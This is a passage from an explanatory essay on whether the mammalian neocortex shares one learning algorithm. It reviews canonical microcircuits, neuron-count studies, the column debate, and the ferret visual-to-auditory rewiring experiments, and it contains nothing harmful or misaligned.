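1. Axons from the thalamus enter the cortex and form most of their synapses in layer IV, with some in layer VI.
2. Neurons in layer IV excite one another and send the signal up to layers II and III.
3. Neurons in layers II and III excite their neighbours, send the signal down to layer V and pass it on to other cortical areas, where it typically arrives in layer IV.
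4. Neurons in layer V excite layer VI and send signals out of the cortex, for example to the brainstem and spinal cord.
5. Neurons in layer VI send axons back to layer IV and to the thalamus, so the circuit influences its own input.
6. Areas further along the pathway send feedback, which mostly avoids layer IV and ends in the layers above and below it.

Inhibitory neurons in every layer keep the excitation from running away.

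The thalamus supplies few of the synapses in this circuit. Martin, Douglas and their co-workers estimated in 1994 that it provided only about 6% of the excitatory synapses on a typical layer IV neuron in the cat's V1. Most of the others came from nearby cortical neurons. Douglas and Martin argued that these local loops amplify weak signals from the senses, while inhibition controls which signals are amplified and by how much.

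A repeating circuit of this kind could run a common algorithm. Theorists have proposed several algorithms it might run, including predictive coding, in which feedback carries predictions and other signals carry the errors. But Douglas and Martin took most of their measurements from a single area of the cat's brain, and calling the circuit "canonical" meant hypothesizing that all the other areas shared it.

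### Counting neurons under a patch of cortex

For decades, the best quantitative evidence of uniformity was a study by Rockel, Hiorns and Powell, "The basic uniformity in structure of the neocortex" (1980). They cut cortex into sections 25 micrometres thick, marked out strips 30 micrometres wide from the surface to the bottom of layer VI, and counted the neurons in each strip. They did this in several areas of five species, the mouse, rat, cat, macaque and human. Nearly everywhere they found about 110 neurons, give or take 10. The exception was V1 in primates, where the same strip held about 270. Since each strip lay under 750 square micrometres of surface, the usual count works out like this:

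110 neurons ÷ 750 square micrometres ≈ 147,000 neurons per square millimetre

The finding suggested that evolution enlarges a cortex by adding more copies of one standard unit. Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex*, tested this idea by counting loose cell nuclei, the method behind the estimate of 86 billion neurons. The number of neurons per unit of cortical surface area varied threefold across nine primate species and the tree shrew, a close relative of primates.

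Other counts differ even more from the standard figure:

| Cortex | Neurons under 1 square millimetre | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most areas of five species | 147,000 | Rockel and colleagues |
| Squirrel monkey, average | 122,998 | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
| Human, average | 80,064 | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
| Cat, primary visual cortex (area 17) | 78,400 | Beaulieu and Colonnier |
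| Cat, second visual area (area 18) | 59,100 | Beaulieu and Colonnier |
| Cat, motor cortex (area 4) | 44,300 | Beaulieu and Colonnier |
| African elephant, average | 10,752 | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |

The squirrel monkey has more than eleven times as many neurons under each square millimetre of cortex as the elephant. Christian Beaulieu and Marc Colonnier published counts from the cat in 1989, which can be compared with Rockel's because the cat was one of his five species. Even the densest area they counted had little more than half as many neurons per square millimetre as Rockel's team reported. Preserved tissue shrinks, and failing to correct for this raises the number of neurons per square millimetre, which may explain part of the gap. Shrinkage is less likely to explain why the cat's visual cortex had nearly 80% more neurons per square millimetre than its motor cortex, since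 both areas are in the same brain.

Carlo and Stevens independently confirmed Rockel's result in five species in 2013, using stereology, which estimates totals from systematic samples of tissue. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reply that five species is a small sample, and that Rockel's team looked at only small portions of each cortex. Their own method covers the whole cortex but averages over all its areas, so the two sides have partly measured different things. Still, Rockel's constant is off by a factor of three among primates and fails badly for the elephant, so it is not a general rule for mammals.

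The number of neurons also varies across a single cortex. *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates* describes an earlier study that divided the cortex of four primate species into small pieces and found the same pattern in all four, with neurons densest in V1. In primates, density is highest in the visual areas at the back and lowest at the front, where neurons are larger on average and have larger dendrites, according to *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* reports two zones of human grey matter that differ in how their neurons are distributed.

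These counts rule out the idea that the cortex is a sheet of identical blocks. They are weaker evidence against a common algorithm, because the same algorithm can run on different numbers of parts. Programmers routinely use the same learning procedure to train artificial neural networks with a hundred units in a layer or ten thousand.

### Whether the column is a real unit

The vision scientist Nicholas Swindale had already questioned the standard unit on other grounds in *Is the cerebral cortex modular?* (1990). He argued that the counts could not show that minicolumns exist, even if they were perfectly constant. A strip 30 micrometres wide with 110 neurons is equally good evidence for units 15 micrometres wide with 55 neurons, or 60 micrometres wide with 220. Rockel's team chose the width of the strip, and a sheet evenly filled with neurons would give a constant count at any width.

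Stained sections of cortex show vertical chains of cell bodies 30 to 50 micrometres apart, which look like minicolumns. But bundles of dendrites run upwards through the cortex at about the same spacing, and Swindale suggested that they might simply push the cell bodies into lines. The dendrites in one bundle could come from neurons in several chains, so it is unclear which neurons would belong to the same unit. Minicolumns can't be defined by descent from a single precursor cell either, because researchers who labelled precursor cells found that some of their descendants always drifted sideways. Nor can minicolumns all be identical. Some large neurons in V1, called Meynert cells, lie a few hundred micrometres apart, so most minicolumns have none.

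Researchers disagreed about the size of the larger columns. Mountcastle made them 500 to 1,000 micrometres wide, while two other supporters, János Szentágothai and John Eccles, said 200 to 300, which would cover between a third and a twenty-fifth of the area. Swindale showed that more careful measurement didn't settle the question. If V1 consisted of copies of one block, its properties should repeat over the same distance, or over simple multiples of it. In monkeys, however, eye preference repeats about every 800 micrometres, preferred angle about every 570, and the concentration of one enzyme every 250 to 350. In the cat's V1, eye preference repeats over a shorter distance than angle does (850 micrometres against 1,100), but in the neighbouring area it repeats over a longer one (1,800 against 1,300). Outside the visual cortex, patterns are often irregular. For example, one input to the cat's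 auditory cortex forms patches with no consistent size or spacing.

Fifteen years later, Horton and Adams (2005) reviewed half a century of research in *The cortical column* and came to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". Differences between species are a large part of the case. Ocular dominance columns occur in macaques, chimpanzees, cats and ferrets, but not in rats, mice, rabbits, sheep or tree shrews. Rodents also lack the orderly orientation columns of cats, as NeuWrite West's *Splitting the Column* notes. Yet individual neurons in a mouse's V1 respond best to edges at a particular angle, so a neuron evidently doesn't need neighbours with the same preference to detect edges.

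Squirrel monkeys allow a neater comparison because some have ocular dominance columns and others don't, so anything that columns do for vision should show up as a difference between the two groups. Adams and Horton (2006), in *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns*, recorded from neurons in nine squirrel monkeys and then stained their brains to see which had columns. They found neurons that responded to only one eye in monkeys without columns. *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system*, a review mainly about fruit flies, adds that the pattern can vary even within one squirrel monkey, and that nobody has yet shown that separating the inputs from the two eyes helps binocular vision.

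In 1992, Dale Purves and colleagues suggested that columns might be "an incidental consequence of the rules of synapse formation", as quoted in *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids*. Neurons that are active together tend to strengthen their connections, and short connections are easier to grow than long ones, so similar neurons may end up side by side whether or not this helps the animal. Some researchers still defend columns as working units. *Columnar connectome* accepts that the tens of thousands of neurons in a column are not functionally identical, but emphasises that they share a preference and respond together to the right stimulus. That is true in many areas of primate cortex, but it doesn't explain how animals without a given type of column manage so well.

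In *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026), the philosopher Philipp Haueis and the neuroscientist Daniel Margulies write that researchers adopted the column mainly to identify a building block that performs the same computation throughout the cortex. They argue that a concept that persistently fails at its central purpose should be dropped, and they discuss a proposal to replace the column with the canonical microcircuit. The microcircuit is easier to defend because it needs no borders. Every neuron can take part in the same pattern of connections with whichever neurons surround it, just as every house on a long street can have the same kind of neighbours without the street being divided into blocks.

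Swindale's explanation of the variety favours a common algorithm. He proposed that columns differ because the cortex stores information in them, and different areas store different information. On his account, V1 is regular because the statistics of a natural scene are much the same in every part of the visual field, while the auditory cortex is irregular because sounds have different features at different pitches. He cited experiments in which cats grew up without seeing a certain combination, such as vertical bars in the left eye, and the columns in their visual cortex changed so that none represented it. He wrote that complicated structures can come from simple rules acting on complicated inputs. If experience shapes columns, an advocate of a single learning algorithm should expect there to be no standard column. However, Swindale's account doesn't explain differences that arise before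 experience or that involve different kinds of cell.

### How areas differ

One of many differences between cortical areas is the number of dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions on a neuron's dendrites that receive most of its excitatory synapses. Guy Elston and Marcello Rosa examined pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, in layer III of macaques and marmosets. According to *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans*, which summarises their results, the dendrites of these cells were small, simply branched and sparsely covered with spines in V1, and became larger, more branched and spinier from one visual area to the next towards the front of the brain. In later work on macaques, Elston found that pyramidal cells in the prefrontal cortex, the area most closely associated with planning, had more than ten times as many spines on their lower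 dendrites as those in V1. A prefrontal pyramidal cell therefore combines far more inputs than one in V1.

Anatomists traditionally described the motor cortex as having no layer IV, so it didn't seem to fit the canonical circuit, which begins in that layer. In 2015, Sarah Beul and Claus Hilgetag outlined a separate circuit for areas without layer IV. But in 2014, Naoki Yamawaki, Gordon Shepherd and colleagues had found a thin band of neurons in the mouse's motor cortex, at the depth where layer IV would normally be. These neurons received signals from the thalamus and sent them to the layers above, as layer IV neurons do elsewhere. At least in mice, the motor cortex therefore looks more like a version of the usual circuit with very little layer IV than like a different circuit.

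Some areas contain types of neurons that others lack. Besides the Meynert cells of V1, Dean and colleagues mention spindle cells, which are large, unusually shaped neurons found in a few frontal areas of humans and most apes. Spindle cells are involved in decision making and recognizing errors, among other things, and their size may help them carry signals quickly between distant parts of the cortex.

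Modern surveys of gene expression compare areas more systematically. In "Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization" (2023), Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues measured which genes were active in individual cell nuclei from eight areas of human cortex, including V1, the motor cortex and the prefrontal cortex. They sorted the cells into 24 broad classes with similar patterns of gene activity. The set of classes was very consistent across all eight areas, but the proportions of the excitatory classes varied a great deal. V1 was the most distinctive area, with an expanded population of layer IV neurons, an unusually high ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons, and some specialised inhibitory types.

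People on both sides can cite this survey. The shared classes suggest a common set of parts, and defenders of the weak version of the claim would predict the changing proportions. But V1's specialised inhibitory neurons are harder to describe as a change in proportions. Gene activity also shows which kinds of cell are present but little about how they are connected.

The largest wiring study so far is MICrONS, whose main results appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The team recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos. They then cut roughly a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into thousands of thin slices, photographed them with electron microscopes and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. The tissue included V1 and parts of several higher visual areas, so the team could check whether a connection rule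 found in one area also held in another. In one of the papers, Zhuokun Ding and colleagues reported that neurons with similar responses were more likely to form synapses with each other than their positions alone would predict, both within and between areas.

That is evidence for a common rule in the visual cortex, and it fits the idea that neurons that are active together strengthen their connections. It doesn't show whether the same rule holds for touch, movement or planning, because the tissue came from the visual areas of one mouse. Other learning rules might produce the same pattern.

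Jaeho Seol, an independent researcher, argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) that cortical areas solve different problems with qualitatively different structures and are not rescaled copies of a template. He contrasts V1, which has a dense layer IV, with an area specialised for motion, which has thick layers V and VI. But rescaling a template could change the thickness of its layers. Seol also grants that a boundary between areas doesn't reveal which algorithm runs on either side, so his conclusion that the areas differ qualitatively lacks enough support.

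### One algorithm with different settings

Defenders of the weak version reply that all these differences, including the number of spines and the balance of cell types, are settings that evolution has adjusted to suit what each area usually has to learn.

Changing a single setting can have large effects, as a very simple model of the local excitatory loop illustrates. Suppose that *r* is the activity of a group of neurons, *I* is the input from outside, *w* is the strength with which the neurons excite one another, and *τ* is the time in which their activity would fade without the loop. Then:

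*τ* × (rate of change of *r*) = −*r* + *wr* + *I*

If *w* is below 1, activity settles at *I* ÷ (1 − *w*), over a time proportional to *τ* ÷ (1 − *w*). With *w* = 0, the group passes its input on unchanged. With *w* = 0.9, it amplifies the input tenfold and takes ten times as long to respond and to fade. With *w* = 1, the group adds up its input over time and holds the total after the input stops, acting as a simple memory. If *w* is above 1, activity climbs until the neurons reach their maximum rate, and the group acts like a switch that stays on.

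Rishidev Chaudhuri, Xiao-Jing Wang and colleagues applied this idea to the macaque in 2015. They built a model of 29 cortical areas that all had the same local circuit. They linked the areas using connections measured in real brains and made excitation stronger in areas whose neurons have more spines. The model's sensory areas responded quickly and their activity soon faded, while activity in its frontal areas lasted much longer, as it does in living monkeys. The graded excitation and the connections between areas were enough to produce this difference, without a special design for the frontal cortex. The model didn't learn, so it supports the idea of a shared circuit more than the idea of a shared learning rule.

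The reply also risks making the common-algorithm claim impossible to refute with anatomical evidence, because any difference between areas could count as a setting. A programmer can turn any two programs into "one program with a setting" by putting both in the same file and adding a switch that selects between them.

Description length can limit this. Suppose that two areas each need a program of 1,000 lines. If the programs have 900 lines in common, a combined version takes 900 + 100 + 100 = 1,100 lines, plus the switch. If they have nothing in common, it takes 2,000 lines plus the switch, and the result is a single algorithm in name only. The number of lines saved by combining the programs measures how much the areas share. Nobody can yet write such a program for a real piece of cortex, but the comparison clarifies what kind of evidence would support a single algorithm.

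Gradual change between areas would favour a single algorithm with different settings, because a few numbers can describe a gradient. Spine counts and neuron density mostly do change gradually from the back of the primate brain to the front. Parts found in one area with no counterpart elsewhere would favour separate algorithms, if those parts do something essential. V1's specialised inhibitory neurons are a candidate. Researchers could silence them, or their nearest equivalent in an animal, and see whether the area loses an ability that no adjustment of the ordinary circuit can restore.

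The most relevant measurements would be of learning itself. Researchers can make two connected neurons fire in a controlled order and record how the synapse between them changes. If the same sequence strengthened synapses in one area and weakened them in another, the areas would seem to follow different learning rules. But the rule varies even within a single area. In some layer V neurons, a sequence that strengthens synapses close to the cell body weakens those far out on the dendrites. To show that two areas follow different rules, researchers would have to find differences between them that go beyond the variation within each area.

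Cortical areas also differ in their chemical signals. Dopamine, for example, influences how synapses change, and in primates the axons that release it are much denser in the frontal cortex than in V1. The frontal cortex may therefore learn more from reward than V1 does. If both areas use dopamine in the same way, this could still be a different setting of the same learning algorithm; otherwise, it could be a separate algorithm.

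### From similar wiring to similar computation

The equation above also exposes a weakness in the argument from anatomy, because the same diagram of connections describes an amplifier, a memory and a switch. An anatomist who saw only which neurons were connected could not tell them apart. Similarly, a neuron that fires when the sum of its two inputs reaches a threshold can perform three different logical operations with almost the same wiring. With a threshold of 1, it fires if *either* input is active, and with a threshold of 2, it fires only if *both* are. If the threshold is 1 and the second connection is inhibitory, it fires only if the first input is active *without* the second.

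Even a complete and accurate wiring diagram may not be enough to explain how a circuit works. Seol recounts a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a microprocessor found in early home computers such as the Apple II. Engineers know all of its roughly 3,510 transistors and how they connect. Jonas and Kording ran three video games on a simulation of the chip and removed transistors one at a time. Removing some of them stopped one game but not another, because those transistors perform general operations that only some of the games use. Someone who didn't know this could conclude that the chip has transistors for *Donkey Kong*. None of the methods revealed how the chip processes instructions.

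The chip ran all three games on the same circuitry, so uniform hardware can carry out very different procedures. A processor is an extreme case, because engineers built it to run any program, and the cortex has no obvious equivalent of loading one. But the example still weakens a common argument against uniformity, which is based on damage to one area abolishing one ability. The area wasn't necessarily designed for that ability, just as no transistor in the chip was designed for *Donkey Kong*.

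Differences in anatomy also don't prove that two areas compute different things. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Versions with very different connection strengths produced nearly the same rhythm. Two areas of cortex with different numbers of spines or different mixes of cells could likewise perform the same computation, in which case it would be wrong to count those differences as evidence against uniformity.

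The computation an area performs in an adult is only indirect evidence about the common-algorithm claim, because the claim is about how areas learn. Learning sets many of the connection strengths, so two areas could start with the same circuit and learning rule, receive different inputs, and end up with one amplifying its inputs and the other storing them. Similar anatomy makes a shared learning rule possible but doesn't establish it, since the rule depends on molecules at the synapse that don't appear in a wiring diagram. The cerebellum has an even more regular circuit than the cortex, and researchers still debate how it learns.

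The canonical microcircuit is therefore best seen as evidence against the most extreme alternative, that every area has its own separately designed circuitry. Evolution has clearly reused a set of cell types, layers and connections throughout the cortex, and a designer could presumably do the same. To find out whether evolution also reused a learning algorithm, experimenters have to change the input to a piece of developing cortex and see what it learns to do.

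## Ferrets whose eyes were connected to the hearing pathway

In 1988 Mriganka Sur, Preston Garraghty and Anna Roe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported the best-known experiment of this kind. They operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes would reach the primary auditory cortex (A1), let the animals grow up, and then examined A1's responses. If A1 learns from whatever it receives, it should come to process visual signals roughly as the primary visual cortex (V1) does, whereas if it is designed only for sound, it should extract little information from them.

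### The operation

Nerve fibres from a ferret's retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, normally end mainly in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) and the superior colliculus. The LGN is the part of the thalamus that relays visual signals to V1, and the superior colliculus is a midbrain structure that helps an animal turn towards things it sees. Signals from the ears travel through the inferior colliculus, just behind the superior one, to the medial geniculate nucleus (MGN), which relays them to A1.

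Ferrets suit the experiment because their brains are very immature at birth. Fibres from the thalamus have reached the area beneath the cortex but have not yet grown into it (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000, *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*). A surgeon can therefore change which signals the thalamus will pass on before the cortex has received any.

The operation and the growth that follows it go like this:

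1. Within about a day of birth, the researchers anaesthetise the ferret and open its scalp along the midline to reach the midbrain.
2. They destroy the superior colliculus, so many retinal fibres lose their usual target. In the early experiments they also removed the visual cortex, which made much of the LGN wither and left even fewer places for the fibres to go.
3. They cut the MGN off from the inferior colliculus, so it no longer receives signals from the ears.
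4. Retinal fibres grow into the MGN and form synapses there.
5. The MGN's own fibres grow into A1 as usual, but now carry signals from the eyes.

The surgery changes the signals that A1 receives but leaves the fibres from the MGN to A1 in place. *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging* notes that retinal fibres in the rewired MGN form separate clusters for each eye, as they do in the LGN, but that the MGN's cells keep their normal arrangement. Later work in Sur's laboratory found that the incoming fibres line up along a chemical gradient already present in the MGN. Some of the order in the signals that reach A1 therefore comes from the hearing pathway itself, before any learning in the cortex.

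### What the auditory cortex did with vision

When the ferrets were adults, Sur's group recorded from single neurons in A1 and found many that responded to light. Some responded best to edges at a particular angle or to movement in a particular direction, as neurons in V1 do. In *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992) compared such neurons in more detail with those of normal visual cortex and found that they had typically visual properties.

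Roe, Pallas and colleagues found in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* that the neurons in rewired A1 also formed a map of the visual field, representing both dimensions of the retina. This is surprising because A1 normally maps only one dimension. The cochlea, the sense organ for hearing, sorts sounds along a line from low pitch to high, and A1 repeats that line. The pitch its neurons respond to changes in one direction across its surface and stays the same in the other.

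Sharma, Angelucci and Sur then asked whether rewired A1 had an orientation map, the orderly layout in V1 in which neurons that prefer similar angles sit together. In 17 adult ferrets, six of them rewired, they presented moving stripes at different angles while filming the exposed cortex, which reflects slightly less light where neurons are active. Four rewired ferrets had clear orientation maps in A1. In two normal ferrets, the stripes produced no measurable signal there, so the operation had not just exposed a strong visual response that A1 normally has.

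The map in rewired A1 was cruder than the one in V1. Both maps contained pinwheels, which are points around which patches for different angles are arranged like slices of a pie. Rewired A1 had a quarter as many pinwheels in an area of the same size, and its patches were larger and less regularly spaced. But its individual neurons were as selective for angle as those in V1.

| | Normal V1 | Rewired A1 | Normal A1 |
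|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | No visual map |
| Average visual response, in spikes per second | 14.2 | 13.7 | Not measured |
| Patches of neurons connected to one injected point | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Regularity of those connections | Highest | Intermediate | Lowest |

The last two rows come from a dye-like tracer that travels backwards along axons. Sharma and colleagues injected it at one point to see which other neurons in the same area sent axons there. In normal A1, these neurons lay in a band along the direction in which pitch stays constant. In rewired A1, they lay in scattered patches spread mostly across that direction, more like the pattern in V1. The connections also tended to link places that preferred the same angle, though less clearly than in V1. So the visual signals had affected the connections within A1.

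According to MIT News, Sur said that rewired A1 had "less graceful organization" than V1. Its neurons were sharply tuned, but its map was rough. In 1997 Michael Weliky and Lawrence Katz found the opposite pattern in V1 when they scrambled its input by artificially stimulating the optic nerve of young ferrets. The neurons became poorly tuned, but the map looked normal. The two experiments suggest that a neuron's selectivity depends heavily on the pattern of its input, while the layout of the map depends more on the tissue. Sharma and colleagues warn, however, that the artificial stimulation began late in development and may have been too unspecific to disturb the map.

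Neurons in the anterior auditory field, which receives signals from A1 and from the auditory thalamus, were just as selective for angle as those in A1. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, also found that the connections between the auditory areas of the two hemispheres had changed, although the connections from the thalamus had stayed the same.

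The effect also occurred in hamsters whose retinal fibres Douglas Frost had redirected into the pathway for touch. Their somatosensory cortex contained the same functional types of visual neuron as normal visual cortex, in similar proportions. Touch, like hearing, has a relay in the thalamus and a primary area in the cortex, so this extends the finding to another species and another sense, but not beyond the primary sensory areas.

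### Whether the animals could see with it

Neurons can respond to light even if the animal can't use the signal. In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether ferrets could use it after being rewired in only one hemisphere. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite side of the visual field, so the experimenters could choose which one a light would stimulate. As the Mind Hacks blog post *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, the ferrets first learned to go left when a light stimulated the normal hemisphere and right when they heard a sound. When the experimenters then showed a light to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets went left, although they should have gone right if activity in A1 always registered as sound.

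The operation had spared the LGN in these ferrets, so some visual signals might still have reached V1 on the rewired side. The researchers therefore destroyed the LGN and a neighbouring visual part of the thalamus, but the ferrets' performance hardly changed. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped detecting lights presented to the rewired hemisphere but still responded well to sounds, which the intact hemisphere could process. This shows that the ferrets needed the rewired cortex to respond to the lights.

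It is less clear why the ferrets interpreted activity in A1 as visual. They had months to learn what that activity corresponded to. An object moving across the visual field would excite normal visual cortex in one hemisphere and rewired auditory cortex in the other, so the rest of the brain had many chances to link the two. The rewired A1 also received no sound through its usual route. The result is good evidence that a cortical area's role depends on its input, but the learning may have happened outside A1 as much as within it.

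In a second experiment, the ferrets used the rewired pathway to distinguish stripes with different spacings, although this pathway could not resolve stripes as fine as the normal one can. That same year, Frost and his co-workers found that rewired hamsters could distinguish visual patterns even though they lacked the normal route from the retina to V1.

### Two readings of the ferrets

Supporters of a common algorithm infer that cortex learns to process whatever input it receives. *Metaplasticity framework for cross-modal synaptic plasticity in adults* cites the behavioural experiment in support of the idea that cortical circuits are functionally equivalent, but cautions that specialised anatomy might limit this. Sur himself gave the idea qualified support, telling Reuters that if a person lost the visual cortex, other areas could take over its function "in principle, but not in practice"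 (quoted in Bioprocess Online, 2000).

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer (2023) argue that cortical areas never take on fundamentally new functions, and they interpret the ferret experiments much more cautiously. They would accept the experiments as evidence of a new function only if A1 received a new input, performed a new computation, and the ferrets' behaviour relied on both. They call the experiments "seminal" and accept that A1 drove the visual behaviour. But detecting a light doesn't require neurons selective for angle, so in their view nobody has shown that the animals used the new orientation map, and A1 might just have applied its ordinary ability to detect a signal.

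This objection is partly right. Besides detection, the ferrets could distinguish stripes by their spacing, and the hamsters could distinguish patterns. But an animal can judge spacing without using a map of angles. A closer test would be to train rewired ferrets to choose between vertical and horizontal stripes with the same spacing, then silence A1.

Makin and Krakauer also argue that A1 and V1 were alike from the start. Both areas process signals from the thalamus with much the same local circuit, so A1's wiring was already suitable for visual input. Sur's group made a similar suggestion in 1988, writing that primary sensory areas may perform "certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality".

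This argument is persuasive against a radical change in A1, but it has little force against a common algorithm, which would make the two areas alike from the start. Makin and Krakauer's alternative is that A1 runs a computation that works for more than one sense. That is close to the restricted version of the common-algorithm claim that Andrew Saxe and others proposed for the primary sensory areas. The disagreement is mostly about whether A1 changed its computation or applied the same one to new input.

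They also call it an open question whether vision would have developed if the fibres had led to the prefrontal cortex, which lacks some of the features that A1 and V1 share. The rewiring experiments don't answer this, which leaves the largest gap in the evidence for anyone who hopes to build a mind from one algorithm, because planning and reasoning depend heavily on the prefrontal cortex.

The experiments also leave open whether A1 learned from visual input or the input only switched on a built-in program for vision. The rough map doesn't settle this, since a built-in program might run badly in tissue with the wrong connections. Experimenters could test it by raising rewired ferrets among stripes of only one angle. If A1 learns, a disproportionate share of its neurons should respond most strongly to that angle, as happens in the V1 of normal cats raised this way. Even that result would show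 only that A1 can learn about edges, not that it uses a general-purpose algorithm.

The poorer vision is hard to interpret for a different reason. The strong version of the claim predicts that A1 will match V1 only if it receives equivalent signals through equivalent connections, and it received neither. Sharma and colleagues report that most of the retinal input to rewired A1 comes from W cells, while V1 gets its input from X and Y cells. W cells generally carry less detail. The connections from the MGN had also developed for a one-dimensional map of pitch. The poorer vision could result from either difference, or from circuitry in A1 that evolution tuned for sound, as the weak version predicts. Comparing A1 with a V1 that received only W-cell signals would help distinguish these explanations.

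Philosophers have argued over the same shortfall because it bears on multiple realisation, the thesis that different physical structures can carry out the same mental function. If auditory cortex can support vision, that looks like an example. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro deny that it is one, because the ferrets' vision was degraded and so was not the same function. Mallatt and Feinberg (2021), in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, defend several other examples against Polger and Shapiro but agree with them about this one.

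Degraded vision matters less to the common-algorithm claim, which concerns how an area learns, not whether it ends up with identical abilities. Polger and Shapiro's test also requires the physical structures to differ in a relevant way. So a closer resemblance between rewired A1 and V1 strengthens the case for a shared algorithm but weakens the case that two different structures produced the same function.

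Another experiment shows how much the *outgoing* connections of an area or relay still matter. Mice quickly learn to fear a sound that comes before a shock, partly because the MGN sends signals directly to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. They usually learn to fear a light more slowly. In 2004 Jessica Newton and others in Sur's group rewired mice so that visual signals reached the MGN. The animals then learned to fear a light about as quickly as a sound, because the visual signals now travelled along the hearing pathway's route to the amygdala. This change in what the mice learned easily required no change in the cortex's learning rule.

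### How an area gets its identity

By the time surgeons operate on the ferret, its brain already has a future visual cortex at the back and a future auditory cortex at the side. In the late 1980s, two proposals framed the debate over how these areas came to be there.

Pasko Rakic, a neuroscientist at Yale, proposed in 1988 that the embryo contains a *protomap*, a provisional map of the cortex that input from the thalamus completes. Cortical neurons form from dividing cells deep in the brain and move outwards along long supporting fibres. Rakic suggested that the dividing cells already differ by position and that their descendants carry this information to the surface. Dennis O'Leary proposed in 1989 that the early cortex is closer to a *protocortex*, a sheet whose regions have similar potential and become distinct areas largely through the nerve fibres that reach them.

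The best support for the protocortex idea came from transplants. The somatosensory cortex of rats and mice contains barrels, which are clusters of neurons in layer IV that each correspond mainly to one whisker and are absent from visual cortex. In 1991 Bradley Schlaggar and O'Leary transplanted pieces of visual cortex from late-stage rat embryos into the somatosensory cortex of newborn rats. Fibres carrying whisker signals grew into the transplants, and barrels formed there in an arrangement resembling the normal one.

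Outgoing connections can adapt as well. Young neurons in layer V of the visual cortex send axons towards the spinal cord but later lose them, while similar neurons in the sensorimotor cortex keep theirs. O'Leary and Brent Stanfield found in 1989 that the new location of transplanted neurons determined whether they kept these axons. Visual neurons that developed in the sensorimotor region kept them, and sensorimotor neurons that developed in the visual region lost them.

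But transplanted tissue can keep some traits of its original location. Mary Barbe and Pat Levitt tracked a protein that marks limbic cortex, which is involved in emotion and memory. When they transplanted future limbic tissue from rat embryos on about the twelfth day of gestation, it took on the identity of its new surroundings. Tissue transplanted two days later kept making the limbic protein. Schlaggar and O'Leary's tissue was older than this and still formed barrels. So a patch of cortex can commit early to making certain molecules but remain able to arrange its circuits around new input for much longer.

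A cortical neuron's original identity may matter more when the surrounding brain is mature. In 2015 Kimmo Michelsen, Pierre Vanderhaeghen and colleagues grew neurons with a visual identity from mouse stem cells and transplanted them into adult mice with damaged cortex. In damaged visual cortex, the neurons rebuilt many of the lost long-distance connections, and some responded to visual stimuli. The same kind of neuron did not integrate significantly into damaged motor cortex.

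Experiments that move the areas themselves provide strong evidence for a built-in map. Early in development, a small region at the front of the cortex releases a growth factor called FGF8, which is most concentrated near its source. In 2001 Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove altered this signal in mouse embryos by using electrical pulses to insert genes into the developing brain. Extra FGF8 at the front shifted the barrels towards the back, while blocking some of it shifted them forwards. Adding a second source at the back produced a partial second set of barrels, even though the researchers had not altered the whiskers or any other sense organ.

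Mice with no input from the thalamus still form at least the beginnings of cortical areas. In 1999, Emily Miyashita-Lin, John Rubenstein and colleagues studied mutant mice whose thalamic fibres never reached the cortex. These mice die around birth, before mature areas could develop, but several genes were already active in their normal regional patterns. Two of these genes code for surface molecules that help cells recognise one another and guide growing axons. The early map therefore doesn't depend on signals from the senses, and it probably helps the right fibres reach the right place.

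Input then divides and refines the layout set by early signals. In 2013 Shen-Ju Chou, O'Leary and colleagues removed the connections from the LGN to the cortex in mice. A visual region still formed at the back of the brain, but the differences in gene activity that normally separate V1 from neighbouring visual areas did not appear. A year later, Gabrielle Pouchelon, Denis Jabaudon and colleagues destroyed the thalamic relay for touch in newborn mice. Fibres from another part of the thalamus, which helps to signal pain, connected to the primary somatosensory cortex instead. Layer IV neurons there switched on genes typical of the neurons those fibres normally reach, and responded to painful stimuli as well as touch. The ferrets' A1 had also passed the stage of early patterning when visual signals arrived, but input could still change how it developed.

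These results are strong evidence against the extreme form of either theory. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* describes the now common view that the cortex begins as a layered sheet with shared features, which opposing gradients of signalling molecules and gene-controlling proteins divide into regions. Neural activity later helps form structures such as barrels. The paper adds that biologists don't yet understand well how sharp borders form between areas. Comparisons between species also count against both extremes. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* shows that the areas for touch, hearing and vision have similar relative positions in a mouse, a ghost bat and an opossum, but the bat, which hunts by echo, has an enlarged auditory cortex and the mouse has an enlarged area for touch.

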